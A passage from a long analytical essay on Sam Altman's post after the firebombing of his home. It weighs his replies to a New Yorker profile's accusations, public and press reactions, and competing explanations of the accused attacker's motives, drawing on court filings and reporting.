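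| He misinformed the board or left it uninformed about safety | Toner, in her own name since 2024; Hilton, on the India release | He handled himself badly in "a conflict with our previous board" |
| He accused the Amodeis of plotting, then denied it | Amodei's notes and one anonymous person | A general apology to "people I've hurt" |
| He denied that a provision in the Microsoft deal existed | Amodei's notes and recollection | Nothing |
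| The inquiry produced no written report, and he misstated who received briefings | Anonymous insiders; OpenAI has published no report | Nothing |
| OpenAI broke its computing promise to the safety team | Leike, in his own name, and four anonymous people | Nothing specific; he was "always working for the mission" |
| He made a private pact with Brockman and Sutskever about his job | All three men confirm it | Nothing; he is proud of refusing Musk sole control |

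In his clearest concession, which is about the board, Altman accepts that he behaved badly and that the company suffered for it. But he describes a conflict, in which both sides might have behaved badly, while the directors' complaint was about what came before it. They said they dismissed him because they could no longer believe him. A reader could accept the whole admission and still think the directors had no good reason to dismiss him.

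Altman recasts the accusation most when he describes himself as "conflict-averse". He had already given Farrow and Marantz this explanation, telling them that he had long been a people pleaser, that this had caused problems and that he had changed over time. Farrow thought this was very likely sincere and said that the profile treats it with sympathy, but also that it doesn't explain the behaviour away.

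Altman's explanation that he is averse to conflict fits some of the evidence. A man who hates disappointing people might well promise the same job to two of them, or tell an angry colleague that an unwelcome provision isn't in the contract. But someone who avoids conflict doesn't usually call two senior colleagues into a room and accuse them of plotting against him, or campaign behind a director's back to have her removed, as Toner says he did. Even where the explanation fits, it only supplies a motive, since Altman could have deceived people in order to avoid conflict. He has in effect admitted to one of the two traits the unnamed board member described, the wish to please, but hasn't addressed the other, an indifference to deceiving people.

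The post also differs from the profile on whether Altman can change. In the post, he describes himself as "trying to get a little better each year", while the people on the 2023 call remember him saying that he could not change his personality. He may have been exhausted and angry on that call, so it would be unfair to hold him to the remark. But evidence that he has improved would have to come from people who have worked with him since, and the post includes none.

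On Musk, the profile partly supports Altman. Mowshowitz, who is otherwise very critical of Altman, thought its account of the two men's falling-out agreed with Altman's version and contradicted Musk's. The profile also describes a pact Altman made with Brockman and Sutskever, under which he would become chief executive and resign if both of them asked him to. Altman disputed how the magazine characterised this and said he took the job only because they wanted him to. Brockman called the pact informal and "purely altruistic". The board was alarmed when it learned of the pact, because dismissing a chief executive is normally the board's decision. Altman left the pact out when he wrote about resisting Musk. His promise, at least an informal one, that other people could remove him complicates that story only a little.

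The ring of power passage may contain another reply to the profile. Farrow told Remnick that the profile quotes an executive who called the conflict in the industry "Shakespearean", and Altman used the same word in the post. The word may simply be common in Silicon Valley. But if Altman took it from the profile, the passage is a reply to Amodei's line about the problem being "Sam himself", because it blames an ambition that affects everyone who competes to control AGI. Marantz, who also mentioned Sauron's ring, said something similar on the radio, that people in this contest come to think anything is worth doing to win. The argument is awkward as a defence, because if wanting to control AGI makes people do crazy things, we should expect the head of a leading AI company to have done some of them.

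### Why Altman might not have tried to rebut it

Altman started writing within hours of the attack. Casey Newton of Platformer, who went on to criticise the post, first wrote that he was tempted to leave it alone because it followed a traumatic event. To answer the profile properly, Altman would have had to go through old contracts, board minutes and messages, some nearly seven years old, which was too much to expect that night. The post also included a photograph of his child, and it would have been strange to argue about the provisions of a Microsoft deal beneath it.

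Altman also had legal reasons for caution. In the coming trial, Musk was asking for Altman's removal as chief executive, TheWrap reported, and Musk's lawyers could have used anything specific that Altman wrote about what he had told the old board. OpenAI was also preparing to sell shares to the public, and companies doing so usually limit what their executives say. Altman may have left details out of his admissions to sound contrite without giving lawyers much to quote, or he may not have had the details in mind that night.

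For these reasons, his silence about an accusation is very weak evidence that it is true. These reasons explain less well why he called the profile incendiary without saying whether he thought it was wrong. He had already answered several of the accusations when the magazine asked him about them, and he could have said in one sentence that he stood by those answers.

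## How readers received the post

When someone on X criticised Altman's use of the word "incendiary", he replied that it was a bad word choice and that he wished he hadn't used it, Feiner reported in *The attacks on Sam Altman are a warning for the AI world*. He also mentioned having had a "tough day", according to The Decoder. He probably replied that same weekend, because The Decoder reported the reply when it still had no information about who had attacked the house or why.

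In his reported reply, Altman addressed only the word. He did not say he had been wrong to think the profile had put him in more danger, so the reply is more a courtesy to Farrow and Marantz than a change of mind. He seems to have said little else about writing the post. Fortune described the post in a later article about his daily routine, but he gave the interview for that article before the attack.

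Readers argued about the post. Some sympathized with Altman as a frightened parent and thought he had written candidly. Others condemned the attack but didn't believe what he wrote, or thought he was using the attack to repair his image. A few approved of the attack. Many held a mixture of these views, which is easiest to see in their arguments with each other.

### The first hour on Hacker News

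The technology forum Hacker News belongs to Y Combinator, which Altman ran before OpenAI. Frontpage's copy of the forum's discussion covers roughly the first hour, and most of the comments in it are hostile to him.

The most common response was probably to condemn the violence but reject the post. One commenter wrote that it is never acceptable to attack someone physically like this, then said that Altman's line about democratising AI "rings incredibly hollow" because OpenAI had abandoned its open-source roots. Another said that none of his statements about prosperity for everyone, getting safety right and not concentrating power matched what he had done over the past five years. Several people brought up OpenAI's military work and lobbying.

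Some commenters defended Altman. One thought he was just reminding people that the head of a powerful company is also a human being, with a husband and a child whom a fire could kill. The same commenter considered the family photograph a fair response to the magazine's illustration of Altman choosing between faces. When someone accused Altman of using his child as a shield, another user replied that he was only living with his family. Someone else offered the "unpopular opinion" that the post was well written, and was told that the opinion wasn't unpopular but that the post was hard to believe.

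One exchange shows how hard it was to say exactly what was wrong with the post. A reader called it "transparently disingenuous", and another, who was willing to believe that Altman was dishonest, asked which part. The first reader answered that Altman pretends to care about the harm AI will do but insists that the world must have AI anyway. This is a poor argument, because a government can build a motorway knowing that people will die on it and still care about road deaths. Readers who compared the post with OpenAI's conduct had a better case, because conduct can at least contradict a stated belief.

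A user called tyre argued that the whole post was image management. In tyre's view, Altman saw the attack as a chance to look human while people were losing trust in him and some of OpenAI's plans were failing, and he wanted sympathy to give him time to gather power. Another commenter complained that Altman spent a few seconds on his family and then moved on to personal publicity.

tyre's theory is partly plausible. Altman said he hoped the photograph would affect how people behaved towards him, and he didn't need to list OpenAI's achievements to write about the attack. But the theory would explain almost anything he might have published. tyre could also have called an angrier post a bid for sympathy, or a humbler one a better performance. Someone who already distrusts Altman can reasonably read the post that way, but it gives other people little reason to start distrusting him.

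Other readers doubted that Altman was important enough for any of this to matter. One compared him to the head of Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001, claiming to hold the key to the world's energy. Another asked why OpenAI and its rival Anthropic talk as if they control humanity's future when Chinese developers, who let anyone download their models, are perhaps six months behind. Someone replied that if AI progress becomes explosive, a six-month lead is effectively infinite. Altman's ring of power argument also depends on how long a lead would last.

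A few commenters went beyond hostility. One hoped that the next attacker wouldn't miss. Others defended political violence in general, citing the American and French revolutions, or argued that ordinary people have no other means of influence against the very rich. A user called SpicyLemonZest replied that the taboo on violence protects workers as well as executives. When the taboo was weaker, in the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, company bosses sent private armies to shoot at labour movements. A few people suggested without evidence that Altman had staged the attack, though police had already arrested a man at OpenAI's headquarters.

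One user also alleged that Altman had got the discussion removed from the site's front page. Another thought the software had probably demoted it automatically, as it does when a discussion has more comments than votes. That user soon reported that the discussion was back in second place, apparently because a moderator had stepped in. Automatic demotion is a much more likely explanation, and having more comments than votes would suggest how heated the argument was.

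### Does an insincere promise help?

SpicyLemonZest and tyre also had the most useful argument in the discussion, about Altman's statement that OpenAI should not have all the power. SpicyLemonZest thought it was good for the heads of powerful companies to say such things, even when people suspect they don't mean them, because it creates a "permission structure" for everyone else to act on them. For example, a senator who wants to restrict OpenAI could quote Altman's line that the democratic process should remain more powerful than companies, and OpenAI's lobbyists would then have to explain why it didn't apply to this restriction.

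According to tyre, Altman makes these statements to prevent laws that would limit his power, because people won't bother to pass such laws if they trust that he doesn't want power. tyre said this had worked for Altman repeatedly.

SpicyLemonZest objected that Altman had loudly asked for such laws and pointed to a policy proposal OpenAI published that month. tyre listed what OpenAI had actually promised in it: to collect feedback by email, offer fellowships and research grants of up to $100,000 (with up to $1 million in credit for using OpenAI's models), and hold discussions at a new workshop in Washington. tyre contrasted these promises with the company's quieter lobbying against particular rules.

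tyre's argument about the proposal is stronger, because none of those actions would restrict OpenAI. But SpicyLemonZest's general point doesn't depend on Altman's motives, since anyone can quote a public promise regardless of why it was made. And a reassuring statement makes people less wary only if they believe it. Hardly anyone in that discussion did, though legislators may be more trusting.

They both overlooked how vague Altman's promise was. If he had promised to support independent inspections or accept a particular law, outsiders could check whether he kept his word, so the promise would be useful even if he regretted making it.

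### What news outlets put first

People who read about the post in the news could get very different impressions of it. TheWrap and The Philadelphia Inquirer, for example, did not quote any of the same sentences. TheWrap quoted the photograph passage, the complaint about the article and the apology at length, but left out the passage about the ring of power and the appeal to de-escalate. The Philadelphia Inquirer, which ran a Washington Post story, gave the post a single paragraph late in the piece and quoted only the lines in which Altman empathized with people who dislike technology and appealed for calm.

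Wong's Los Angeles Times story *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman addresses Molotov cocktail attack on his home* (2026) presented the post as a response to criticism of AI, which she said appeared to have prompted the attack. An Associated Press story in Fortune (2026) said the post addressed the threats against Altman. Axios' *Sam Altman home attacks spark concern over AI-motivated violence* (2026) highlighted his call for a good-faith debate, while Mother Jones (2026) read the post as an accusation against reporters.

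| Outlet | How it presented the post | What it quoted or described first |
|---|---|---|
| TheWrap | A response to an "incendiary" profile | The photograph passage, after the word "incendiary" |
| The Decoder | An admission of mistakes and a comparison with the ring of power | The phrase "Ring of Power" |
| TechRadar | A "furious" post that mixed grievance with confession | The photograph passage |
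| Los Angeles Times (Wong) | A response to criticism of AI | The photograph, in paraphrase |
| Associated Press, in Fortune | A response to threats | His reason for publishing the photograph |
| The Verge (Feiner) | Partly an attempt to blame critical coverage | The line about the "incendiary article" |
| The Philadelphia Inquirer | An appeal for calm | His empathy with "anti-technology sentiments" |

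None of these outlets treated the post mainly as an apology. The Decoder came closest, opening with the mistakes Altman admitted, and it didn't mention the photograph. PC Gamer, unusually, put the ring of power in its headline.

"Furious" is an exaggeration. Altman did say he was "pissed", but only the short passage about the article is angry, and most of the post is about his hopes for AI and his regrets. TechRadar's article is fairer than its headline, though it calls his closing line about fewer explosions in fewer homes "almost glib". That seems right about the tone, since a play on "explosions" is an odd way to finish after describing an attempt to burn down your house, even if it was an attempt at gallows humour. Feiner's description of the post as partly blaming the press is defensible because she wrote "appeared to" and went on to quote Altman's statement that much criticism of the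 industry is sincere and valid.

Timing explains some of the differences. The Decoder had no information about the motive for the attack, so it naturally concentrated on Altman and his dispute with the magazine. By 13 and 14 April, prosecutors had described a document about human extinction, and coverage of the attack had shifted to fear of AI. Reporters then needed Altman's remarks on that fear more than his account of his 2023 removal.

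### Colleagues, rivals and officials

The prominent people reporters quoted that week mostly responded to the attack and said little or nothing about the post. Nathan Calvin, who works for the AI policy group Encode, wrote that nobody should normalise or justify the attack, whatever their disagreements with Altman or OpenAI, and that everyone deserves to be safe at home with their families. Mowshowitz, despite his harsh view of Altman's honesty, quoted Calvin in *Political Violence Is Never Acceptable* and linked to the post as Altman's account of what happened.

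Feiner reported that Elon Musk, who owns a rival AI company and was about to face OpenAI in court, agreed with a post on X whose writer disliked Altman but called violence unacceptable. Altman had just written that he was proud of denying Musk control of OpenAI, so Musk's response was restrained, at least as Feiner describes it.

Sriram Krishnan, a technology investor who advises the White House on AI, was much less restrained. He wrote on X that "doomers", meaning people who warn that AI could destroy humanity, should look seriously at what they had "helped incite". Feiner describes him as taking up Altman's theme. Both men connected words with violence, but Altman complained about a magazine profile of himself, while Krishnan blamed a book and a movement that warn of extinction. San Francisco's district attorney, Brooke Jenkins, also spoke of "incendiary rhetoric" about AI at her news conference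 on 13 April, but she was talking about the debate in general and did not single out the profile.

People at OpenAI disagreed about how to treat critics. In its official statement, the company called robust debate an important part of a healthy democracy and said there was no place for violence against anyone, whichever side they were on. Chris Lehane, its policy chief, told the San Francisco Standard on 14 April that some of the conversation about AI was "not necessarily responsible" and had consequences. His remark was close to what Altman had written about the power of words, though by then Altman had probably withdrawn the word "incendiary".

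Two days later Jason Wolfe, who works at OpenAI on making AI models follow human values, publicly objected to Lehane's remarks. *The attack on Sam Altman exposed a dark underbelly*, a CNN report by Duffy, says Wolfe wrote that it was bad for public discussion to lump all critics together as doomers and suggest that they shouldn't voice their concerns. He thought OpenAI should earn trust by being honest about risks and supporting public oversight. After reading Lehane's full remarks, Wolfe said his impression of them had changed, since Lehane had acknowledged legitimate reasons to question AI. Still, an employee had publicly corrected an executive within a week of the attack, so OpenAI's staff evidently didn't all agree on what Altman's appeal should mean in practice.

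Reece, the software developer who had criticised the profile, was one of the post's friendlier readers outside the company. He wrote that some bloggers had twisted the debate into exaggerations that assume the worst about people, which he thought unhelpful and perhaps dangerous. He said that he avoided personal attacks and did not vilify the industry's leaders. He is one of the few people who say the post changed what they did, though the gunfire, which he took for a second attack on the house, also seems to have affected him. Newton, in Platformer, instead asked who had inflamed the debate in the first place.

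### Approval of the attack, and the claim about age

Some people on social media were openly pleased about the attack. Duffy found several X users who called it "justified" and one who called the attacker and Luigi Mangione "heroes". Mangione is accused of killing the chief executive of the insurer UnitedHealthcare. Duffy described the recent attacks as the work of a fringe and pointed out that the main groups campaigning on AI safety had quickly condemned the one on Altman's home.

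In Fortune's *Online response to the attack on Sam Altman's house*, Roytburg (2026) reported a split between generations. She wrote that older commentators mostly expressed remorse and wished Altman well, while comments on Instagram and TikTok generally expressed the opposite. She quoted four of these comments, including one that called for the attacker's release and another that urged someone to repeat the attack. She also wrote that Altman's plea had been "to no avail", because two people in their twenties were arrested after the gunfire on Sunday.

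This is weak evidence for a divide by age. Roytburg gave no ages for the four commenters and no count of comments on either side. She also compared professional pundits, who write under their own names and have reputations to protect, with people typing a few words under a video. The two groups would probably sound different even if everyone were the same age. The gunfire isn't evidence of a divide either, since OpenAI said it had no connection to Altman.

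Roytburg's other evidence is a Gallup poll of Generation Z, people born roughly between 1997 and 2012. More than half of those living in the United States use AI regularly, but less than a fifth feel hopeful about it, about a third say it makes them angry and nearly half say it makes them afraid. A poll of one generation can't show how it differs from others, but Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a national poll published on 30 March, found that seven in ten Americans expect AI to reduce the number of jobs and that Generation Z is the most pessimistic. So young people do seem gloomier about AI, at least about its effect on work. Neither poll included questions about violence, and people can be angry about AI without wanting someone to burn down an executive's house.

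Roytburg interviewed Alex Hanna, who researches the social effects of AI. Hanna thought most of the angry people were ordinary consumers who had been promised one thing and got another. If she is right, the commenters who cheered may have had little in common with a man allegedly worried about extinction.

Comment threads do not measure public opinion, because people choose whether to join in, those with strong feelings are more likely to, and a few can post many times, as several did on Hacker News. Technology workers may also see AI differently from everyone else. The New Republic's *The AI Industry Is Discovering That the Public Hates It* cites Stanford's AI Index, in which 73% of AI experts were positive about AI's long-term effect on jobs, compared with 23% of the public.

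*Many Americans don't know who Sam Altman is* (2026), a survey of 2,000 American adults by the polling firm Verasight, is the closest thing to a measure of how the public saw Altman. Verasight ran it from 21 to 23 April, less than two weeks after the post. In it, 28% had an unfavourable opinion of him, 18% had a favourable one, 24% were neutral, and 31% were not familiar with him. Verasight did not ask about the post, and a single survey can't show whether the post changed anyone's opinion. But since nearly a third of Americans didn't know who Altman was even after the attack had been national news, it is unlikely that most Americans had read the post.

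## Whether the profile had anything to do with the attack

Readers could take at least three claims from Altman's suggestion that the profile had made things more dangerous for him:

- The profile caused the attack, and nobody would have thrown a Molotov cocktail at the house that night if The New Yorker hadn't published it.
- The profile raised the general risk to Altman, whether or not it played any part in this attack.
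- Farrow and Marantz were to blame for the danger.

Altman came closest to claiming that the general risk had gone up, and only hinted at a cause. He blamed the reporters mostly by calling their article "incendiary", since an article can put someone in danger just by being widely read, even if its writers did nothing wrong. When he took the word back on X, he withdrew most of his criticism of the reporters, but not the suggestion that their article had made him less safe.

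Nguyen (2026) called that suggestion unsubstantiated in *After the Attack on Sam Altman's Home*. This was fair, since the post gives no evidence for it, but the suggestion can be tested against the court record.

### What the accused man wrote

Most of the public evidence about motive comes from *Criminal Complaint* (Villalobos, 2026), written by the FBI agent who applied for the arrest warrant. When police arrested Moreno-Gama at OpenAI's headquarters, they found a three-part document on him. Villalobos wrote that Moreno-Gama was apparently its author.

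The first part is titled "Your Last Warning", followed by his name. In it he wrote that he had killed or tried to kill Altman, and that if he was going to urge others to kill, he "must lead by example". He also listed the names and addresses of people who appeared to be board members and chief executives of AI companies, and of investors. The second part, whose title refers to "our impending extinction", is about the risk that AI poses to humanity. The third is a letter telling Altman, if he survived, to take it as a divine sign "to redeem yourself".

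Villalobos does not mention the profile or quote any reference to it. This is only moderate evidence that it played no part, because Villalobos quotes just a few lines of Moreno-Gama's document and says the affidavit leaves out facts not needed to justify an arrest. Still, Moreno-Gama wanted people to read what he had written, and he appears to have emailed a similar version to people at his former college in Texas on the day of the attack. The profile was a long, newly published article in a famous magazine about whether the public could trust Altman, whom he allegedly meant to kill. If it had motivated him, he would have had good reason to cite it, and an agent explaining why he chose Altman would have had some reason to quote the citation.

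The list is also evidence against a link between the profile and the attack. Someone who thought the whole industry was about to kill everyone would have reason to collect the addresses of people at other companies, but someone enraged by reports of Altman's dishonesty would have little reason to. The letter is more personal than the list, and the word "redeem" implies a judgement of Altman's character. The profile could have contributed to that judgement, but so could years of earlier criticism.

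Moreno-Gama also seems to have held these views for months. The fullest collection of his alleged earlier posts is in *From AI Doomerism to Molotov Cocktail*, by Garry Tan, who runs Y Combinator, the firm Altman once led. Tan wrote the article as an attack on safety advocates, so his selection is partisan, but he gives dates. According to Tan, Moreno-Gama wrote "it's time to actually act" on 3 December in an online chat group run by PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to the development of the most powerful AI. Around the same time he recommended a book about AI causing extinction, and in January he published an essay that called extinction "nearly certain".

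The essay appeared on a Substack account in Moreno-Gama's name. When reporters asked about the account on 13 April, an FBI official said investigators still had work to do on the material, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. If he wrote the posts, he was already convinced that AI would kill everyone, and was talking about action, four months before the profile came out.

News coverage changed after this evidence became public. The Decoder first described the profile as the article that "allegedly triggered the attack". Its later report, *Man who firebombed Sam Altman's home*, attributed the attack to fear of extinction.

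### When he left Texas

If Moreno-Gama set out before the profile appeared, it can't have been his reason for going. No public filing gives the date he left. Villalobos wrote only that Moreno-Gama had travelled from Texas to California.

*Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack* (Maxwell, 2026) cites a San Francisco Chronicle report on hotel records that the newspaper obtained. They show that Moreno-Gama checked into the Union Square Plaza Hotel in San Francisco on 6 April, the day the profile went online. He spent the night of 8 April in Redding, roughly 200 miles to the north, and checked back into the San Francisco hotel on 9 April. The attack came early the next morning.

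So he left Texas on 6 April at the latest. If the profile prompted the attack, he must have read it within hours of publication, decided to travel to San Francisco and arrived by that night. He could have done this by plane but not by road, because the drive from Spring, the Houston suburb where he lived, takes more than a day. It is much more likely that he had already planned the trip and that the shared date is a coincidence. However, Maxwell's account is second-hand, and an error of a day or two in the records would make the profile a more plausible cause.

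The U.S. Attorney's Office's *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (2026) alleges that he travelled to San Francisco to kill the chief executive. If so, he had decided to do it before he left home, and the profile almost certainly did not give him the idea. The press release attributes this claim to the criminal complaint, but Villalobos's affidavit doesn't state a purpose for the journey. The prosecutors may have inferred it from the document and the list, which is reasonable but doesn't show what he intended on the day he left.

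The hotel records don't rule out that the profile influenced Moreno-Gama after he arrived. He was there for more than three days and could have come across it or heard people discussing it. The authorities have not explained the trip to Redding. Perhaps he was hesitating and returned because of something he read. There is no evidence for this, but a search of his phone might provide some.

Maxwell reported in June that police were trying to identify a possible co-conspirator, a young woman who had phoned the hotel on 8 April to ask for a late checkout on his behalf. If she was involved, the planning probably started earlier, which would make the profile even less important. But the call is weak evidence of a conspiracy, and she may not have known what he allegedly intended.

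### How surprising is the timing?

Without the court record, the strongest argument that the profile had something to do with the attack is that the attack came four days later. That timing is less striking given how often the press criticises Altman. If a major critical article about him comes out once a month, about one day in seven or eight will fall within four days after such an article. With two articles a month, it is about one day in four. These publication rates are guesses, but they may be too low for April 2026. *Why Altman (and AI) is under attack* (Wright, 2026) points out that the Wall Street Journal published an article about Altman's financial conflicts of interest a few days after the attack.

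The claim that the profile raised the general risk is easier to defend, because it doesn't depend on what Moreno-Gama read. A long article that doubted whether Altman could be trusted with the future would have reached some people who were already frightened of AI. A reader who expects AI to kill everyone, and then learns that former colleagues think the man building it deceives people, has one more reason to be angry with him personally.

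How much the profile added to the danger is unknown. A count of the threats Altman received before and after 6 April would help, and OpenAI's security staff may have one, but none is public. On the same day as the profile, OpenAI released a policy document about rethinking the social contract for an age of advanced AI, as the host noted in The Verge's *Ronan Farrow on Sam Altman’s ‘unconstrained’ relationship with the truth*. If reminders of how much is at stake make attacks on AI executives more likely, that document would have added to the danger too, as would most of what the industry publishes.

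The profile plausibly made Altman slightly less safe. The same is true of almost any prominent coverage of him, including flattering coverage that describes him as the man who will bring about superintelligence.

### Did warnings of extinction cause it?

Several people in the industry and the White House blamed safety advocates instead of the press, and Wright collected some of their statements. Sriram Krishnan, the White House adviser, called the attack "the logical outcome" of a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that if anyone builds superhuman AI, everyone will die. Chris Lehane of OpenAI linked the attack to the very dark view of humanity he attributed to "the Doomers". Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who writes a newsletter against what she regards as AI alarmism, read some of the accused man's chat messages and concluded that he had gone through "a long radicalization process"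 shaped by talk of extinction.

Far more evidence supports this explanation of where he got his ideas than supports the theory about the profile. The document found on him is partly about extinction. The posts that Tan attributes to him are also about extinction, and they started months earlier. According to Tan, he also recommended the book that Krishnan blamed.

Krishnan's word "logical" is wrong, however. To get from the book to a Molotov cocktail, a person has to accept roughly the following:

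1. Superhuman AI will kill everyone if companies build it.
2. It is right to kill one person in order to save everyone.
3. Killing Altman would stop companies from building it, or at least delay them by a useful amount.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue for the first step only. Most people reject the second as a rule for private citizens, whatever they think about AI. The third is false because OpenAI would appoint another chief executive and its competitors would carry on. Casey Newton made the same point in Platformer when he called the recent violence "completely ineffectual". An attack would probably also discredit the people who want AI to slow down.

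Tan replies that safety advocates rely too heavily on the third step. When a journalist asked Yudkowsky why he doesn't attack data centres himself, Yudkowsky asked whether the journalist, on reading that he had, would conclude that AI had been stopped. Tan quotes this answer and complains that it treats violence as useless without calling it wrong. He has a point, since an objection based only on effectiveness would disappear if somebody found a target whose destruction would stop AI. But someone who gives one reason against violence may have others, and the practical reason may be the most persuasive to people who already believe the first two steps.

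Tan also says that Yudkowsky "called for airstrikes on data centers". Yudkowsky was writing about governments enforcing an international ban. Many people find that proposal reckless, but it doesn't invite private violence any more than support for bombing a foreign nuclear plant would. Tan also reports that a spokesperson for the Center for AI Safety said people should walk to the AI companies' labs and burn them down. That remark would be a much clearer case of incitement if Tan reports it accurately, but he doesn't show that Moreno-Gama ever heard it.

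Moreno-Gama's connection to PauseAI is disputed. Tan calls him a member who held "six community roles". *Meet the man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman* (Lozano and Oyekanmi, 2026) reports PauseAI's statement that he had no role in the group and posted about 34 messages in its chat. Both descriptions could be accurate. On Discord, the chat service PauseAI uses, a "role" is a label attached to an account, and on many servers users choose their own. Six labels would then be weak evidence of his standing in the group. Tan's more serious allegation is that another member had earlier complained about violent language in the chat and that moderators deleted the complaint. If that is true, PauseAI missed a chance to look into a real problem, though it is unclear whether the complaint was about Moreno-Gama.

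Agustín Covarrubias gave a more careful answer than either side. He co-directs Kairos, a nonprofit that encourages people to work on the risks of advanced AI. He told reporters that it was wrong to blame the AI safety community for the violence. But he also said that people can misread arguments about such high stakes as a justification for extreme action, so preventing radicalisation has to be "an active, ongoing effort". This seems right. A group can accept that its ideas will sometimes reach unstable people without accepting that the ideas are false or that it should have kept quiet.

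### "Stochastic terrorism"

Tan calls the attack the "predictable endpoint" of an ideology. His argument resembles the accusation of "stochastic terrorism" in other political disputes. According to that accusation, a speaker who demonises a target before a large enough audience makes an attack likely, even though nobody can predict who will attack or when. The speaker need not ask for violence or know the attacker.

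The accusation describes something that could happen. If a message makes one listener in ten million violent, nobody will notice the effect in any particular listener, but the effect will matter if a hundred million people hear it.

People usually make the accusation in a form that nothing could disprove. They treat an attack as proof that the speech was dangerous, and the absence of one as luck so far. They don't need to show that the attacker heard the speech, because they can say it influenced him indirectly by changing the general mood. Accusers could use the same reasoning against the New Yorker profile, Yudkowsky's book, and Altman himself, who wrote in 2015 that superhuman AI was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. They could also use it against Krishnan if someone attacked a safety advocate after reading his posts.

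The claim that warnings about extinction increase violence could be tested by checking whether people who follow them commit violence more often than similar people who don't, or whether threats against AI companies rise after a major warning. Nobody in this argument presented such figures. Tan lists three incidents. One is the shooting in Indianapolis, where the note was about data centres and did not mention extinction. Another is an alleged threat in November 2025 by a former member of the protest group Stop AI, which led OpenAI to lock down its San Francisco offices. Excluding Indianapolis leaves two cases in about five months, one of them a threat that nobody carried out, among a very large number of people who have heard that AI might kill everyone. Two cases are a good reason for OpenAI to take security seriously and for campaigners to watch their own forums, but they don't show that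 warnings increase violence overall, since almost any widely shared belief will have a few violent people among those who hold it.

### Political exclusion

Wright proposed a different cause. He thinks some people who fear AI are maddened by seeing rich men block any serious discussion of regulating it. His main examples are a popular Silicon Valley podcast, where an investor with billions of dollars in AI companies argued against more regulation, and Greg Brockman, who has given $50 million to a political fund that opposes AI regulation and the candidates who support it. Wright saw no reason to think Yudkowsky's arguments contributed more to the attack than the impression that people like Brockman were denying those arguments a fair hearing.

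Newton had said something similar on a podcast that Wright quotes. He thought ordinary people see AI as something they didn't ask for and have "no meaningful control over". In Platformer he added that people who believe they can rein in AI companies through votes and laws will be much less likely to turn to violence.

This is a good explanation of why many people are angry about AI, but there is little evidence that it applies to this case. Villalobos quotes nothing about lobbying or political donations. The title "Your Last Warning" might suggest a man who felt that others had ignored earlier warnings, or it might just be a threat. Wright presented his view as speculation about the attacker's "presumably unbalanced mind", but he was too quick to rank the two causes equally. There is direct evidence that Moreno-Gama thought about extinction, and so far none that he thought about Brockman's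 donations.

His explanation might still account for why someone would turn to violence. Fear of extinction can't, because many people believe that AI is extremely dangerous, and nearly all of them write to legislators, join protests, change careers or do nothing. Someone who thinks they have no lawful way to influence AI has one less reason to obey the law. To test this, investigators would need to know whether Moreno-Gama had tried any lawful ways and given up.

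### Individual disturbance

The defendant's public defender, Diamond Ward, gave another explanation in July, saying that he was suffering from acute psychosis at the time of the alleged attack, ABC7 San Francisco reported. She accused San Francisco's district attorney, Brooke Jenkins, of presenting a false and oversimplified account. Prosecutors regard the same events as a deliberate attempt to kill Altman. Jenkins said her office interpreted the behaviour "for just what it is", according to Bloomberg's *Texas Man Charged With Attempted Murder of Sam Altman* (2026).

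No court has decided between these accounts. The defence has an interest in showing that he was ill, and the prosecution in showing that he was responsible for what he did. The evidence of planning doesn't settle the matter, because people with serious mental illness can book hotels and write documents.

If the defence is right, the other explanations still matter, but less. Illness might explain why this man allegedly acted when millions of others with access to the same books and articles did not, but it would not explain why he chose an AI company. People in a disturbed state often build their fears out of ideas already around them, and in 2026 there were many frightening ideas about AI. But that would also weaken the complaint against anyone who published those ideas, since a person in that condition might have fixed on a different danger.

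### Were Farrow and Marantz to blame?

Wright distinguished between making an act more likely and being morally responsible for it, which most people in the argument had not done. He wrote that asking whether words made an act more likely is legitimate and can be useful, because careful speakers can then find less risky ways to make the same point. But he held that speakers are not morally responsible for what other people do in response to their words if the speakers neither supported those acts nor meant to encourage them. He applied this to the New Yorker, Yudkowsky, Krishnan and himself, and added that holding speakers legally responsible for such acts would threaten liberal democracy.

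Even if Moreno-Gama had carried a copy of the profile to Altman's gate, that would not mean Farrow and Marantz had done anything wrong. They reported on how a very powerful man had treated his colleagues and his board. Newspapers could hardly investigate anyone powerful if they were held responsible for the worst thing any reader might do.

Wright's rule is slightly too generous as stated. A journalist who printed the home address of someone receiving death threats would deserve some blame for an attack, even without wanting one, because the danger would be obvious and readers would gain almost nothing. Wright partly allows for this, since he accepts that some lawful speech deserves moral condemnation. A sensible test would weigh the likelihood of harm against the public's need for the information, and would also consider whether the writer could have given it more safely. The profile does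 well on that test. Its subject was important, nobody has shown that it called for hostility towards Altman, and Farrow and Marantz put many of the accusations to him before they published.

Neither reporter seems to have answered Altman's complaint directly. Farrow's interview with The Verge came out after the attack, but he recorded it before he or the host knew the full extent of what had happened at the house, and they did not discuss it. He called the profile "very fair and even generous" to Altman and said that, after listening to Altman's arguments, he had left out some material that might have been sensationalist even if true. If that is accurate, he had already taken some of the care that Altman later accused him of lacking. In the same interview, Farrow said that secretive AI companies and politicians with little appetite for regulation made for "a very combustible situation", a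 point close to Wright's.

The closest the magazine came to an answer was a column by Kyle Chayka, another of its writers. An extract in RealClearBooks' *A.I. Has a Message Problem of Its Own Making* (2026) shows that the column began with the attack and the list of executives. Chayka blamed the industry's own message. He wrote that AI companies rely on a "self-serving paradox", in which the technology is so dangerous that the public must blindly trust the few firms developing it. The technology writer Om Malik quoted this with approval in om.co's *Eat Your Words* (2026) and accused Lehane of blaming others to deflect blame. Malik may be right about Lehane's motives, but Lehane's claim about extinction warnings could still be true. Chayka's argument has the same weakness when used as a reply to Altman, because the industry's faults don't show whether the profile put him in danger.

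### The state and federal cases

Moreno-Gama faces separate state and federal prosecutions. The state charges include attempted murder, attempted arson and possession of a destructive device. The original federal complaint contains only two counts and doesn't include attempted murder, although Bloomberg's report could give the impression that it does. The first count is attempted destruction of property by means of explosives, which carries between five and 20 years in prison. The second, possession of an unregistered firearm, refers to the Molotov cocktail, because federal law classes incendiary devices as firearms. It does not refer to the gun that a housekeeper found two days after the attack in a hotel room registered to him. Federal prosecutors had brought new charges by the time he first appeared in federal court, according to Courthouse News' *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail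 at OpenAI CEO's home*.

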